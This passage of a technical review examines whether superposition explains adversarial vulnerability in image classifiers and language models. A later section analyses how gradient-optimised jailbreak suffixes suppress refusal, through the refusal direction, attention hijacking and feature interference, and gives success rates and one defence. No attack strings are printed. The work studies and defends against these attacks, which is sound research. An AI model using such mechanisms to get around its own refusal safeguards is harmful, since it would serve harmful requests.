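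F could plausibly start low in the last stage of a CIFAR-10 classifier, because a network that separates ten classes almost perfectly may need few features there. Adversarial training makes the classes harder to separate, so the network may retain more variation within each class. F would then rise even if none of the added features helped the network resist attacks.

The main result for network width depends mostly on this last stage. To summarise a whole network, the group fits a line to F against the training budget in each layer, then averages the slopes, weighting each slope by its layer's number of parameters. The last stage of a standard ResNet-18 holds about three quarters of the network's parameters, so the reduction in the early layers hardly affects the average. The reported growth with width is a trend in this average across four widths.

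The fitted lines also combine measurements on clean and attacked images. For an ordinary network, the clean and attacked images are identical, because the matching attack has a budget of zero. For a network trained with a budget of 0.3, half the measurements come from heavily perturbed images. If attacks change the number of active features, as Gorton and Lewis found, the slope reflects changes in both the network and its inputs. Fitting only the clean images would isolate the change in the network.

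F can also change with the scale of the activations. If adversarial training doubled every activation, the reconstruction error in the SAE's loss would quadruple, but the activity penalty would only double. The penalty would then be half as strong relative to the error, so the SAE would tend to use more entries even though the feature directions had not changed. Gorton and Lewis standardised activations partly to avoid such effects, while Bereska and colleagues do not describe such a step.

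The reductions in narrow networks are hard to interpret for a different reason. Bereska and colleagues do not report robust accuracy, so it is unclear whether all the networks learned to resist attacks. An MLP with eight hidden units has about 6,400 parameters on MNIST. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained networks far larger than this still performed at chance level under attack. If the narrow networks failed in the same way, F may have fallen because they learned very little.

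Even if the rise in F is real, it contradicts only Claim 4, that adversarial training reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but a network could become more robust in another way while its features overlap more. They also write that the causal connection has not been established, and propose testing it by limiting superposition through a network's architecture and measuring the network's robustness.

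### How both results could be correct

Reconstruction error depends on how many features each image activates, while F depends on how activity is distributed over the whole data set. The two can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose an ordinary network uses 50 perpendicular features equally often and activates 40 of them on each image, while a robust network uses 100 equally often and activates 34. F rises from 50 to 100, while the error of an SAE with 32 active entries falls from 20% to 6%. Judged by F, the robust network has more superposition, but judged by reconstruction error it has less, even though neither network has overlapping features.

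The tasks differ too. CIFAR-10's ten classes leave a ResNet-18 much more spare capacity than ImageNet's 1,000 classes do. ResNet-18 is small by ImageNet standards, which would put Gorton and Lewis's networks in the scarcity regime of Bereska and colleagues, where F should fall. Nobody has measured F in those networks, so the agreement is only a prediction.

The two studies also trained against attacks of very different strengths. On a standard ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 budget of 5 changes each colour value by about 0.013 if the attacker spreads it evenly. Bereska and colleagues list budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, apparently per pixel, which are 8 to 23 times larger. High-contrast digits can tolerate such changes better than photographs can, so these figures don't show which attacks are harder to resist. Still, "more robust" refers to different conditions in the two studies.

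The budgets that Bereska and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 are probably wrong. Their trend implies that F in a standard ResNet-18 would reach about 18 times its baseline at a budget of 0.3, but the largest increase they report in any layer is fourfold. Their attack on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255, which add up to less than 0.08. Both figures suggest that the real budgets were below 0.1, perhaps close to the usual 8/255 for this data set. The exact values matter because F rose and then fell as the budget increased in some of their other networks.

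### A measurement that would settle Claim 4

A more direct measure is the packing degree of Shi and colleagues. It is the number of features that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the layer's width. To test Claim 4, an experimenter would compare the packing degree and the overlaps between the recovered features in ordinary and adversarially trained copies of the same network. Both copies should process the same clean images, so that the inputs cannot cause any difference.

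It is difficult to identify the same features in an ordinary network and a robust one. Bereska and colleagues propose training one SAE jointly on both. This could show whether adversarial training removes fragile features, replaces them, or adds new ones. In toy models, Elimadi found that it removes them. The experimenter would still have to merge SAE entries that split a single feature, and check that both networks classify images correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces their activations.

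Artificial images would avoid the need for an SAE. A researcher could generate images with several hundred independent properties, such as small shapes or textures, each absent from most images, and train classifiers on labels that depend on all of them. Linear probes would test whether each property can be recovered from the activations, and comparing activations with and without the property would give its direction. Shi and colleagues caution that many properties can be decoded even from networks with random weights, so the experiment would need untrained networks as a baseline.

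The comparison should cover several widths and include robust accuracy, since the effect may depend on capacity. If the packing degree fell only in narrow networks, Claim 4 would be true only where capacity is scarce. If the packing degree stayed the same while harmful overlaps shrank, adversarial training would be rearranging features without storing fewer of them. Neither reconstruction error nor F can reliably detect that change.

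## Why adversarially trained image networks are easier to interpret

If superposition makes networks both vulnerable and hard to interpret, training them to resist attacks should also make them easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues listed this among the effects that fit their proposal. A group at MIT had already reported this effect in 2018 and 2019, mostly by comparing pictures from ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

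### Gradients, inversions and synthetic images

The gradient that attacks such as FGSM follow can be displayed as a picture of which parts of an image affect the prediction most. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made such pictures in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". They only rescaled the values and clipped extreme ones. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

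Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training (on Restricted ImageNet, an L2 budget of 40 instead of 1). Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original photograph, but attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like another class. The researchers call their gradient experiments "only exploratory".

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network, at the layer of a ResNet-50 just before the output. Write R(x) for that layer's activations on image x. To invert a representation, they started from a source image x₁ and changed it until its activations matched those of a target image x₂:

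minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

Altering a source image to bring its activations close to a target image's often left it looking like the source in an ordinary network, but made it resemble the target in a robust one, even if the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. The robust network's activations came close to the target's only when the image changed by much more than the perturbation limit used in adversarial training.

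The group then changed images to maximise the activation of a single unit. In the robust network, maximising a unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test images that activated the unit most also contained that pattern. Maximising one unit, for example, added stripes to a photograph. In the ordinary network, the results usually looked meaningless. Other methods produce better pictures from ordinary networks by adding assumptions about what natural images look like, which makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

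Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate images. They sampled a blurry starting image from a distribution fitted to the chosen class, then used PGD to raise that class's score. They compared their images with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on two measures. The Inception Score is high when the images are varied and another classifier recognises them confidently. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is low when the images' statistics are similar to those of real images.

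| ImageNet images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | not reported |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier won on the first measure, the Inception Score, but lost badly on the second. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the generated images are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the classifier used to calculate the Inception Score, so the favourable score partly measures attack transfer. They also report that robustness does not guarantee meaningful translations between classes. A classifier trained only to tell horses from zebras, and made robust to L-infinity attacks, failed to produce them. They link this failure to classifiers relying on backgrounds when a task is too simple.

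The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust networks and human vision are based mostly on visualisations like these. A person can see from a few units that they are easier to name, but can't tell how many features the layer represents.

### Scoring single units

Recent work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offers numerical scores for how consistently a unit responds to one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a monosemanticity score by comparing all pairs of different images n and m:

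score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the unit's rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. Suppose that images of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.8 and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. A unit that responds only to zebras scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to zebras and teapots scores about 0.45.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes another score and tracks both during SAE training. In SAEs trained on the image network DINOv3, the scores mostly rose at first, then fell and settled. A comparison of robust and ordinary networks would therefore need SAEs at the same stage of training, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

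Such a comparison would score every unit instead of relying on judgements of a few pictures. Gorton and Lewis measured SAE reconstruction error on robust ImageNet networks, but that error describes a whole layer, so even a low value does not show whether any one unit responds to a single feature.

### The superposition reading

Gorton and Lewis argue that without superposition, units can be monosemantic and less noisy. They also explain that attacks on ordinary networks look like noise because an attack changes many features that have nothing in common except that their directions overlap with the target's.

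In the toy model without the ReLU and the bias, the gradient of feature j's reading with respect to the input is row j of WᵀW. For feature 1 of the pentagon, that row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). If each feature were a separate pattern in an image, the gradient picture would show feature 1's pattern at full strength, along with weaker copies of the other four, two of them inverted. Feature 1's own pattern would make up only 40% of the picture's squared length.

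For n evenly spread features in m dimensions, that share is m/n, which reaches 100% when every feature has its own dimension. In a layer with thousands of overlapping features, the rest of the picture would mix thousands of unrelated patterns and could easily look like noise.

Units can still be hard to name after the overlap is removed, because perpendicular features need not line up with individual units. The superposition explanation therefore accounts for clear gradients more directly than for nameable units, which also require a reason for features to line up with units.

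### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an explanation of clear gradients that doesn't depend on the number of features. It assumes that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. A small change along the surface gives another natural image, while a change at right angles to it gives an unnatural one.

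Small random noise u with standard deviation σ in every direction changes the output f by about ∇f · u, so the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone gives an average of σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of this average to the full one is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. So for small noise, a network resists off-manifold changes, relative to changes in all directions, if and only if its gradients lie mostly along the manifold.

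This equivalence does not explain why training for robustness would produce such a network. Srinivas and colleagues suggest a reason using a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖²

A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell natural images apart, so shrinking the on-manifold part eventually reduces accuracy. The penalty applies equally to both parts, but training can shrink the off-manifold part without losing accuracy on natural images.

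A gradient can become clearer without a reduction in superposition. A linear classifier, for example, has no hidden layer in which to pack features, and its gradient is its weight vector. Any part of that vector perpendicular to all the training images has no effect on the classifier's outputs for them, and weight decay removes it. The gradient then contains only directions found in the data.

To test the idea in deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three methods: a gradient penalty, random noise and adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold's directions. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As robust training grew stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both fell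 and accuracy dropped steeply.

They also replaced visual judgement with a measurement. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can estimate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of natural images. They compared this direction with the classifier's gradient, using a standard measure of perceptual similarity. Under all three training methods, similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and that they can't rigorously explain why robust training has this effect.

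The manifold account and the superposition reading can both be correct. In the toy data, if only feature 1 is present, the small changes that keep the input typical are changes in feature 1. In the pentagon, 60% of the squared gradient points towards absent features and so lies off this simple manifold. Reducing the overlap would make the network more robust there. Superposition is one possible cause of off-manifold sensitivity, but the linear classifier shows it is not the only one.

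The decline in gradient clarity after the peak is hard to explain with the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis. If stronger robust training keeps reducing overlap, the gradients should keep getting clearer. But a network that gives up useful features could still produce worse gradients, because its gradients cannot show patterns it no longer detects. Measuring overlap at several strengths of the gradient penalty would test whether gradients get clearer as overlap falls.

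### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li explain in more detail how adversarial training could remove the dense mixtures of features that ordinary training leaves in individual units. Their two-layer network has slightly more than d hidden neurons for d perpendicular features, of which about k are present at a time.

For large d, they prove two results about accuracy:

1. Ordinary training reaches nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs but leaves almost none under attack, with a perturbation of length around 1/√k on inputs of length around 1. Unlimited data, weight decay and much longer training do not help.
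2. Adversarial training that starts from this network and uses a one-step gradient attack reaches nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation of about that length.

The proof starts with neurons that have random weights. By chance, some neurons match one feature slightly better than the others, and training strengthens that match until each responds mainly to one feature. These neurons then also build up the dense mixture, which is a small amount of the weighted sum that determines the label. Even neurons that start as perfect single-feature detectors develop a dense mixture if ordinary training continues.

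The mixture can be a small part of each neuron and still dominate the network's gradient. Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 28, ignoring constants. Each neuron has weight 1 on its own feature and about 0.003 on each of the others, so the mixture makes up about 7% of the neuron's squared length. An input with 28 features activates about 28 neurons, and their mixtures add up because they point the same way, while the neurons' own features are all different. Absent features then account for about 65% of the squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Removing the mixture could therefore make a mostly noisy gradient clear, even though it takes away only 7% of each neuron's squared length.

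Allen-Zhu and Li report similar behaviour in real networks. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to more than 42%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from above 80% to above 65%. Most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. In their visualisations, one deep unit showed a car mixed with other patterns before adversarial training and a cleaner car afterwards.

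The theorem does not guarantee perfectly pure neurons. A network trained against a weak attack may keep part of the mixture, and even with a good attack, the theorem shows only that the mixture no longer affects the output much. Natural images also have more structure than the theorem's data. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the idea to image classification, but describes k as the number of classes, whereas in the theorem k is roughly the number of features present in an input.

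### Mixtures compared with superposition

If all the features have positive weights in the label, a neuron with a dense mixture responds to them with strengths like (1, 0.003, 0.003, …). A row of WᵀW under superposition looks much the same, so measuring only these responses in one unit would not reveal which mechanism produced them.

Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular features so that the mixtures could not come from overlap between features. Adversarial training can therefore remove the mixtures without giving up any feature, whereas removing the interference in a layer with more features than dimensions requires giving some up.

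The two mechanisms also predict different patterns across neurons. Every dense mixture contains the same weighted sum, so one perturbation direction works against all the network's neurons and against independently trained networks, however they arrange their features. In superposition, the unwanted responses depend on which features are neighbours, and attacks transferred poorly between toy networks with different arrangements. An experimenter could subtract each neuron's main pattern from its weights and check whether the remainders share a common component. A strong common component would be evidence for dense mixtures, though related features in real images might produce one too.

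### What clear pictures can show about packing

A simple model shows why a clear gradient cannot settle how tightly a network packs its features. Suppose the network measures feature i by comparing the image with a pixel pattern pᵢ, then stores the result along direction vᵢ. With unit-length directions and no ReLU, the gradient of feature j's reading is

pⱼ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) pᵢ, summed over all other features i

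Adversarial training could make this picture clearer by dropping features, which removes terms from the sum, or by reducing the overlaps vᵢ · vⱼ. It could also remove noise from the patterns pᵢ without changing any overlap. Each of these changes can produce a gradient that follows visible parts of an object.

Maximising a unit's activation can even hide superposition. If a linear unit stores an antipodal pair, its activation is x₁ − x₂. Maximising this produces a clean picture of feature 1 and removes feature 2, so the unit appears to represent only one feature. Minimising it would reveal feature 2. A single unit can't store a pair this way after a ReLU, but features can still overlap across several units.

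Inversion doesn't show how many features a network represents either. A standard ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 pixel values, to 2,048 activations, so many different images must have nearly the same representation, whether the network is robust or ordinary. Robust training changes which images those are. In the toy model, the hidden layer loses three of the five input dimensions whether the network stores all five features as a pentagon or stores only two of them. A perturbation of the same size can move the hidden vector further in the pentagon, which fits the results of Engstrom and colleagues, but any other source of sensitivity would have the same effect.

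In the last stages of the wider ResNet-18s that Bereska and colleagues trained, adversarial training increased the number of effective features. If monosemanticity scores also rose there, units would have become easier to name even though the layer used more features. Measuring the overlaps between those features would then show whether the network had separated them or had only cleaned up the patterns it uses to detect them.

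## Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes in language models

If attackers exploit overlap between features in image classifiers, they might exploit it in language models too. The main concern there is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) divides jailbreaks into wrappers, which add text around the original request, and rewrites, which rephrase it.

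An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually meaningless to people, that an algorithm chooses and an attacker adds to the end of a request. Most of the suffixes discussed below come from GCG, a gradient-guided search.

### How text differs from images

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a language model's input is made of tokens from a fixed list, which can't be altered slightly. A suffix attack is therefore limited by the suffix's length rather than by the size of a change. Each added token may activate some features strongly, whereas the interference account of image attacks relies on slight changes to many features.

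A meaningless suffix still resembles an adversarial example in one respect. It leaves the request unchanged, so refusing is still the correct response.

Persuasive and role-play prompts differ from optimised gibberish because their meaning affects the response. A model may detect that a prompt presents a harmful request as fiction and answer anyway, because training rewarded it both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones. This explanation, called competing objectives, would apply even to a network whose features were all perpendicular. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Interference is a more plausible explanation for jailbreaks that use optimised gibberish.

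### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated

r = (mean activations on harmful instructions) − (mean activations on harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best. Erasing this vector from the activations made the models answer many harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

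Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. It is also probably not the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

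Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They gave it 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes left it high.

A much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, then tested every suffix on the other requests. They measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from refusal, how far it shifted them in all other directions, and how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without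 a suffix.

The table converts their regression coefficients into odds ratios. Each figure is the factor by which the odds of success change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| Model | Push away from refusal | Shift in other directions | Refusal reading without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
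| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) |

How strongly a suffix pushed the model away from refusal was the best predictor of its success in every model except Vicuna. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tested on explained at most about 5% of the variation in success.

These results show where suffixes act but not how. The activation's component along r is closely tied to whether the model refuses, so a suffix that prevents refusal should lower it under almost any explanation. The suffix may keep the model's refusal features from activating, activate a feature that opposes refusal, or activate many unrelated features whose contributions along r add up to a negative total.

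The two shifts that Ball and colleagues measured cannot distinguish the last two possibilities. Suppose a suffix activates 100 unrelated features, each with strength 1 and an overlap of −0.05 with the refusal direction. If the features are otherwise randomly arranged, the refusal reading falls by 5 and the activations move by about 10 in other directions. A single compliance feature with strength 10 and an overlap of −0.5 also lowers the reading by 5 and moves the activations by 8.7 in other directions.

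### Suffixes that act as features

Some suffixes carry a meaning the model can use, even if people cannot read it. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised suffixes on harmless questions to make the model answer in poems or structured lists of points. They then added the same suffixes to 500 harmless prompts and 520 harmful ones. Some suffixes were real tokens, while others were vectors that need not correspond to any text, inserted directly into the model's representation of its input.

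| Suffix | Llama 2 7B: harmless answers in the style | Llama 2 7B: attack success | Mistral 7B: harmless answers in the style | Mistral 7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| List, tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Poem, vectors | 94.2% | 3.8% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| List, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

A genuine feature is the best explanation because each suffix had a recognisable effect on harmless prompts. But a suffix can control style without stopping the model from refusing. On Llama 2, which has the stronger safety training, the poem and list suffixes controlled style about equally well, but only the list suffixes worked as jailbreaks.

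Zhao and colleagues trace the difference to how strongly a suffix dominates the model's final activations. With the list vectors, the final activations correlated at 0.78 with those for the suffix alone, while with the poem vectors they correlated at 0.95 with those for the harmful request alone. These correlations don't explain why lists dominate more than poems.

The feature that matters may be helpfulness rather than style. Every answer used to optimise these suffixes was helpful, so a suffix could represent "answer the question" as well as "use a list". Optimising suffixes on helpful answers in no particular style would help separate the two.

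Zhao and colleagues also optimised suffixes on harmful requests and tested them on harmless prompts. Some made the answers repetitive or added programming content, but the researchers could not recognise any effect from others. Interference could more easily explain the suffixes with no recognisable effect. Even a meaningful suffix might suppress refusal through overlap, if the direction for lists pointed partly away from the direction for refusal. The researchers did not measure the angles between feature directions.

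### Suffixes that dominate attention

A language model uses attention to move information between tokens. At each position, an attention head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then combines information from them in those proportions. A suffix that receives more weight therefore leaves less for the harmful request.

A suffix can suppress refusal by drawing attention away from the request, without any overlap between features. Suppose a head gives the request 80% of its attention weight and writes 0.8 units along the refusal direction. If a suffix reduces the request's share to 20%, the head writes only 0.2 units. Arditi and colleagues found this kind of shift in Qwen 1.8B, where the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended to the adversarial suffix instead of the instruction.

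*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied 1,200 suffixes, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, and nearly all the attacks then failed. The block also stopped most attacks when the researchers started the model's answer with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than produce a compliant opening.

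They then tested the reverse on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful attack to the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Attention is the only direct route from one token position to another, so blocking all of it would stop a suffix from working under any theory. Blocking only the route to the formatting tokens is more informative, because it stopped the suffix from working even though the suffix could still influence the words of the answer directly.

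Ben-Tov and colleagues measured a suffix's influence as its share of the attention output at the last formatting token. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. Suffixes with more influence also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured influence only on failed attacks, so it is not just a by-product of success.

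Weakening this influence also works as a partial defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens and cut them by 90%. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They did not test adaptive attacks.

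Attention routing explains these results best. Interference could still occur one step earlier, because an attention weight depends on the dot product between a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier position. Unrelated features in the suffix could together produce a key that closely matches the query. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not identify which directions the mechanism amplifies, so their results neither support nor exclude this possibility.

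### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also traced jailbreaks through circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) found that the most important components attended to the system prompt, the user's instruction and the suffix at once. The paper interprets this as competition between safety constraints and the jailbreak. The finding fits less well with the idea that a suffix works simply by drawing attention away from the instruction.

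*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) maps how internal features influence one another during an attack. Attacks that rerouted these paths of influence more tended to be more successful, with a correlation of 0.46. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and the reported p-value implies a sample of about 30. Successful attacks typically activated new features, while failed ones simplified the computation. The new features could result from interference, but they could equally represent the meaning of the attack.

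*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* compares the most active SAE features across suffixes optimised on different models. The Jaccard index, which is the number of these features two texts share divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each suffix contributes the same number of features, 0.36 means that two suffixes share slightly more than half of them.

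Optimisation does not choose features arbitrarily. This result is consistent with attacks using genuine features, but models whose features overlap in similar ways could also lead attackers to the same features. Interference can come from many weakly active features, so looking only at the most active ones is a poor way to find it.

Other SAE studies start with the features that produce refusal. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), earlier work found that these features become less active under jailbreaks. The paper proposes searching for safety features that an attack has suppressed, since methods that look only at active features miss them. Lost attention, a competing feature or interference earlier in the network could suppress a refusal feature.

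### Control over activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, avoided the problem of discrete tokens by changing activations directly, just after the model converts tokens into vectors. The goal was to force the model to continue a random text with a random sequence of tokens. This measures how much control an attacker can gain, although it doesn't involve refusal.

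The longest sequence that the attacker could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of controlled input tokens, t_max is the length of the forced sequence, and κ is a constant for each model. Letting the attacker control only half the dimensions of each vector had the same effect as halving a.

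| Model | Dimensions per token, d | Output tokens controlled per input token, κ | Dimensions needed per output token, d/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

Fort argues that models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because an attacker who controls many input dimensions can easily determine an output with few. The results support the proportionality within each model. The number of dimensions is a weaker guide across models, since Pythia 1.4B and Phi-1 have the same width but differ threefold in κ.

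Replacing whole tokens gives far less control than changing activations. In Pythia 70M, an attacker had to replace 8 to 12 input tokens to force one output token. But each token carries only about 16 bits of choice, while its activation vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each. Controlling one bit of output takes 8 to 12 bits of input when replacing tokens and about 22 when changing activations, so the two attacks are much closer when measured in bits.

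Interference is not needed to explain this scaling, and Fort did not measure features. The models do compute scores for about 50,000 vocabulary entries from far fewer dimensions, with 98 entries per dimension in Pythia 70M and 20 in Pythia 2.8B, but control per dimension hardly changed between the two. This comparison does not fairly test the readout formula, because the formula gives the largest change for a perturbation of fixed length, and Fort describes no limit on the perturbation's size.

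### Steering with unrelated features

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for interference in language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues used SAEs for two small models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. They added one feature's direction to the activations and measured whether the model's next-word predictions moved towards the other feature's topic.

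The predictions changed, and changed more when the directions overlapped more, even after the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. Some of the effect is expected from geometry, since adding a vector raises the reading along every direction that overlaps with it. The experiment adds evidence that this change affects the model's output.

Gong and colleagues also placed text that activates an overlapping feature before the prompt, which is closer to an attack through ordinary input. They tested the overlapping pairs from the two small models on larger ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, overlapping text brought location words into the top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random text and 37.2% for text about locations. Other results were inconsistent. In Pythia 70M itself, overlapping text produced science words less often than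 random text did (23.1% versus 28.6%).

Some of the pairs may also be more related than they look. The group showed another language model two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, one overlapping strongly and the other weakly, and asked which pair was more closely related. The model chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Part of the overlap may therefore reflect real associations in language rather than a lack of space.

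### A test for interference in refusal

An SAE can divide a suffix's effect on refusal into contributions from individual features. If the suffix changes the strength of feature i by Δaᵢ, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the change in the refusal reading is

Σ Δaᵢ (vᵢ · r̂) + the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct

If interference is responsible, most of the fall should come from many weakly active features unrelated to harm, refusal or compliance. If a suffix acts as a genuine feature, a few strong and relevant features should account for most of the fall. If attention routing is responsible, the fall should occur mainly because features of the harmful request and of refusal become less active.

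Researchers calculate r as the difference between two averages, so it includes a little of every feature that is more common in one set of prompts than in the other. If recipes appear only among the harmless prompts, a recipe feature will point away from refusal because of the choice of data, even if the model had room to represent recipes and refusal separately. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and format would reduce this problem.

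The overlaps should also predict which suffixes succeed. The prediction has to use only the unrelated features, because adding up all the contributions just reproduces the total push that Ball and colleagues measured. It should be more accurate than a prediction from the same feature strengths with the overlaps shuffled. To test causation, an experimenter could add the unrelated features, at the same weak strengths, to a harmful request without a suffix. Refusal should become less likely, and equally active features with no overlap should have less effect.

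No study appears to have connected measured overlaps to jailbreak success in this way. Ball and colleagues measured the total push but did not divide it into features. Gong and colleagues measured overlaps, but they steered towards topics such as locations rather than away from refusal. The hypothesis that suffixes work through interference therefore remains untested, and attention routing has the strongest causal evidence so far.

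The choice of SAE would matter for such a test. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found jailbreaks easier to interpret in Llama than in Gemma 2, and attributed this to the Llama SAE being trained on conversations instead of general text. As with attacked images, an SAE that lacks the relevant features could make one meaningful change look like interference. The SAE's readings would also have to remain reliable under attack.

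## Attacks on sparse autoencoder readings

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo superposition by giving each overlapping feature its own dictionary entry. But a standard SAE reads those entries much as the toy model reads its features, with a dot product and a threshold. If interference makes that kind of readout easy to attack, SAE readings should be too.

### Interference in the encoder

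For an activation vector h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, entry j of an SAE first computes

wⱼ · h + bⱼ = aⱼ (wⱼ · vⱼ) + Σ aᵢ (wⱼ · vᵢ) + bⱼ

where wⱼ is the entry's encoder direction, bⱼ is a bias and the sum runs over all other features. The SAE then sets weak results to zero, using a ReLU, a threshold learned for each entry (a JumpReLU) or, in a TopK SAE, a rule that keeps only the k largest. The sum is the interference term from the toy model. Training can turn wⱼ away from the features that interfere most often, but under superposition it cannot remove every overlap.

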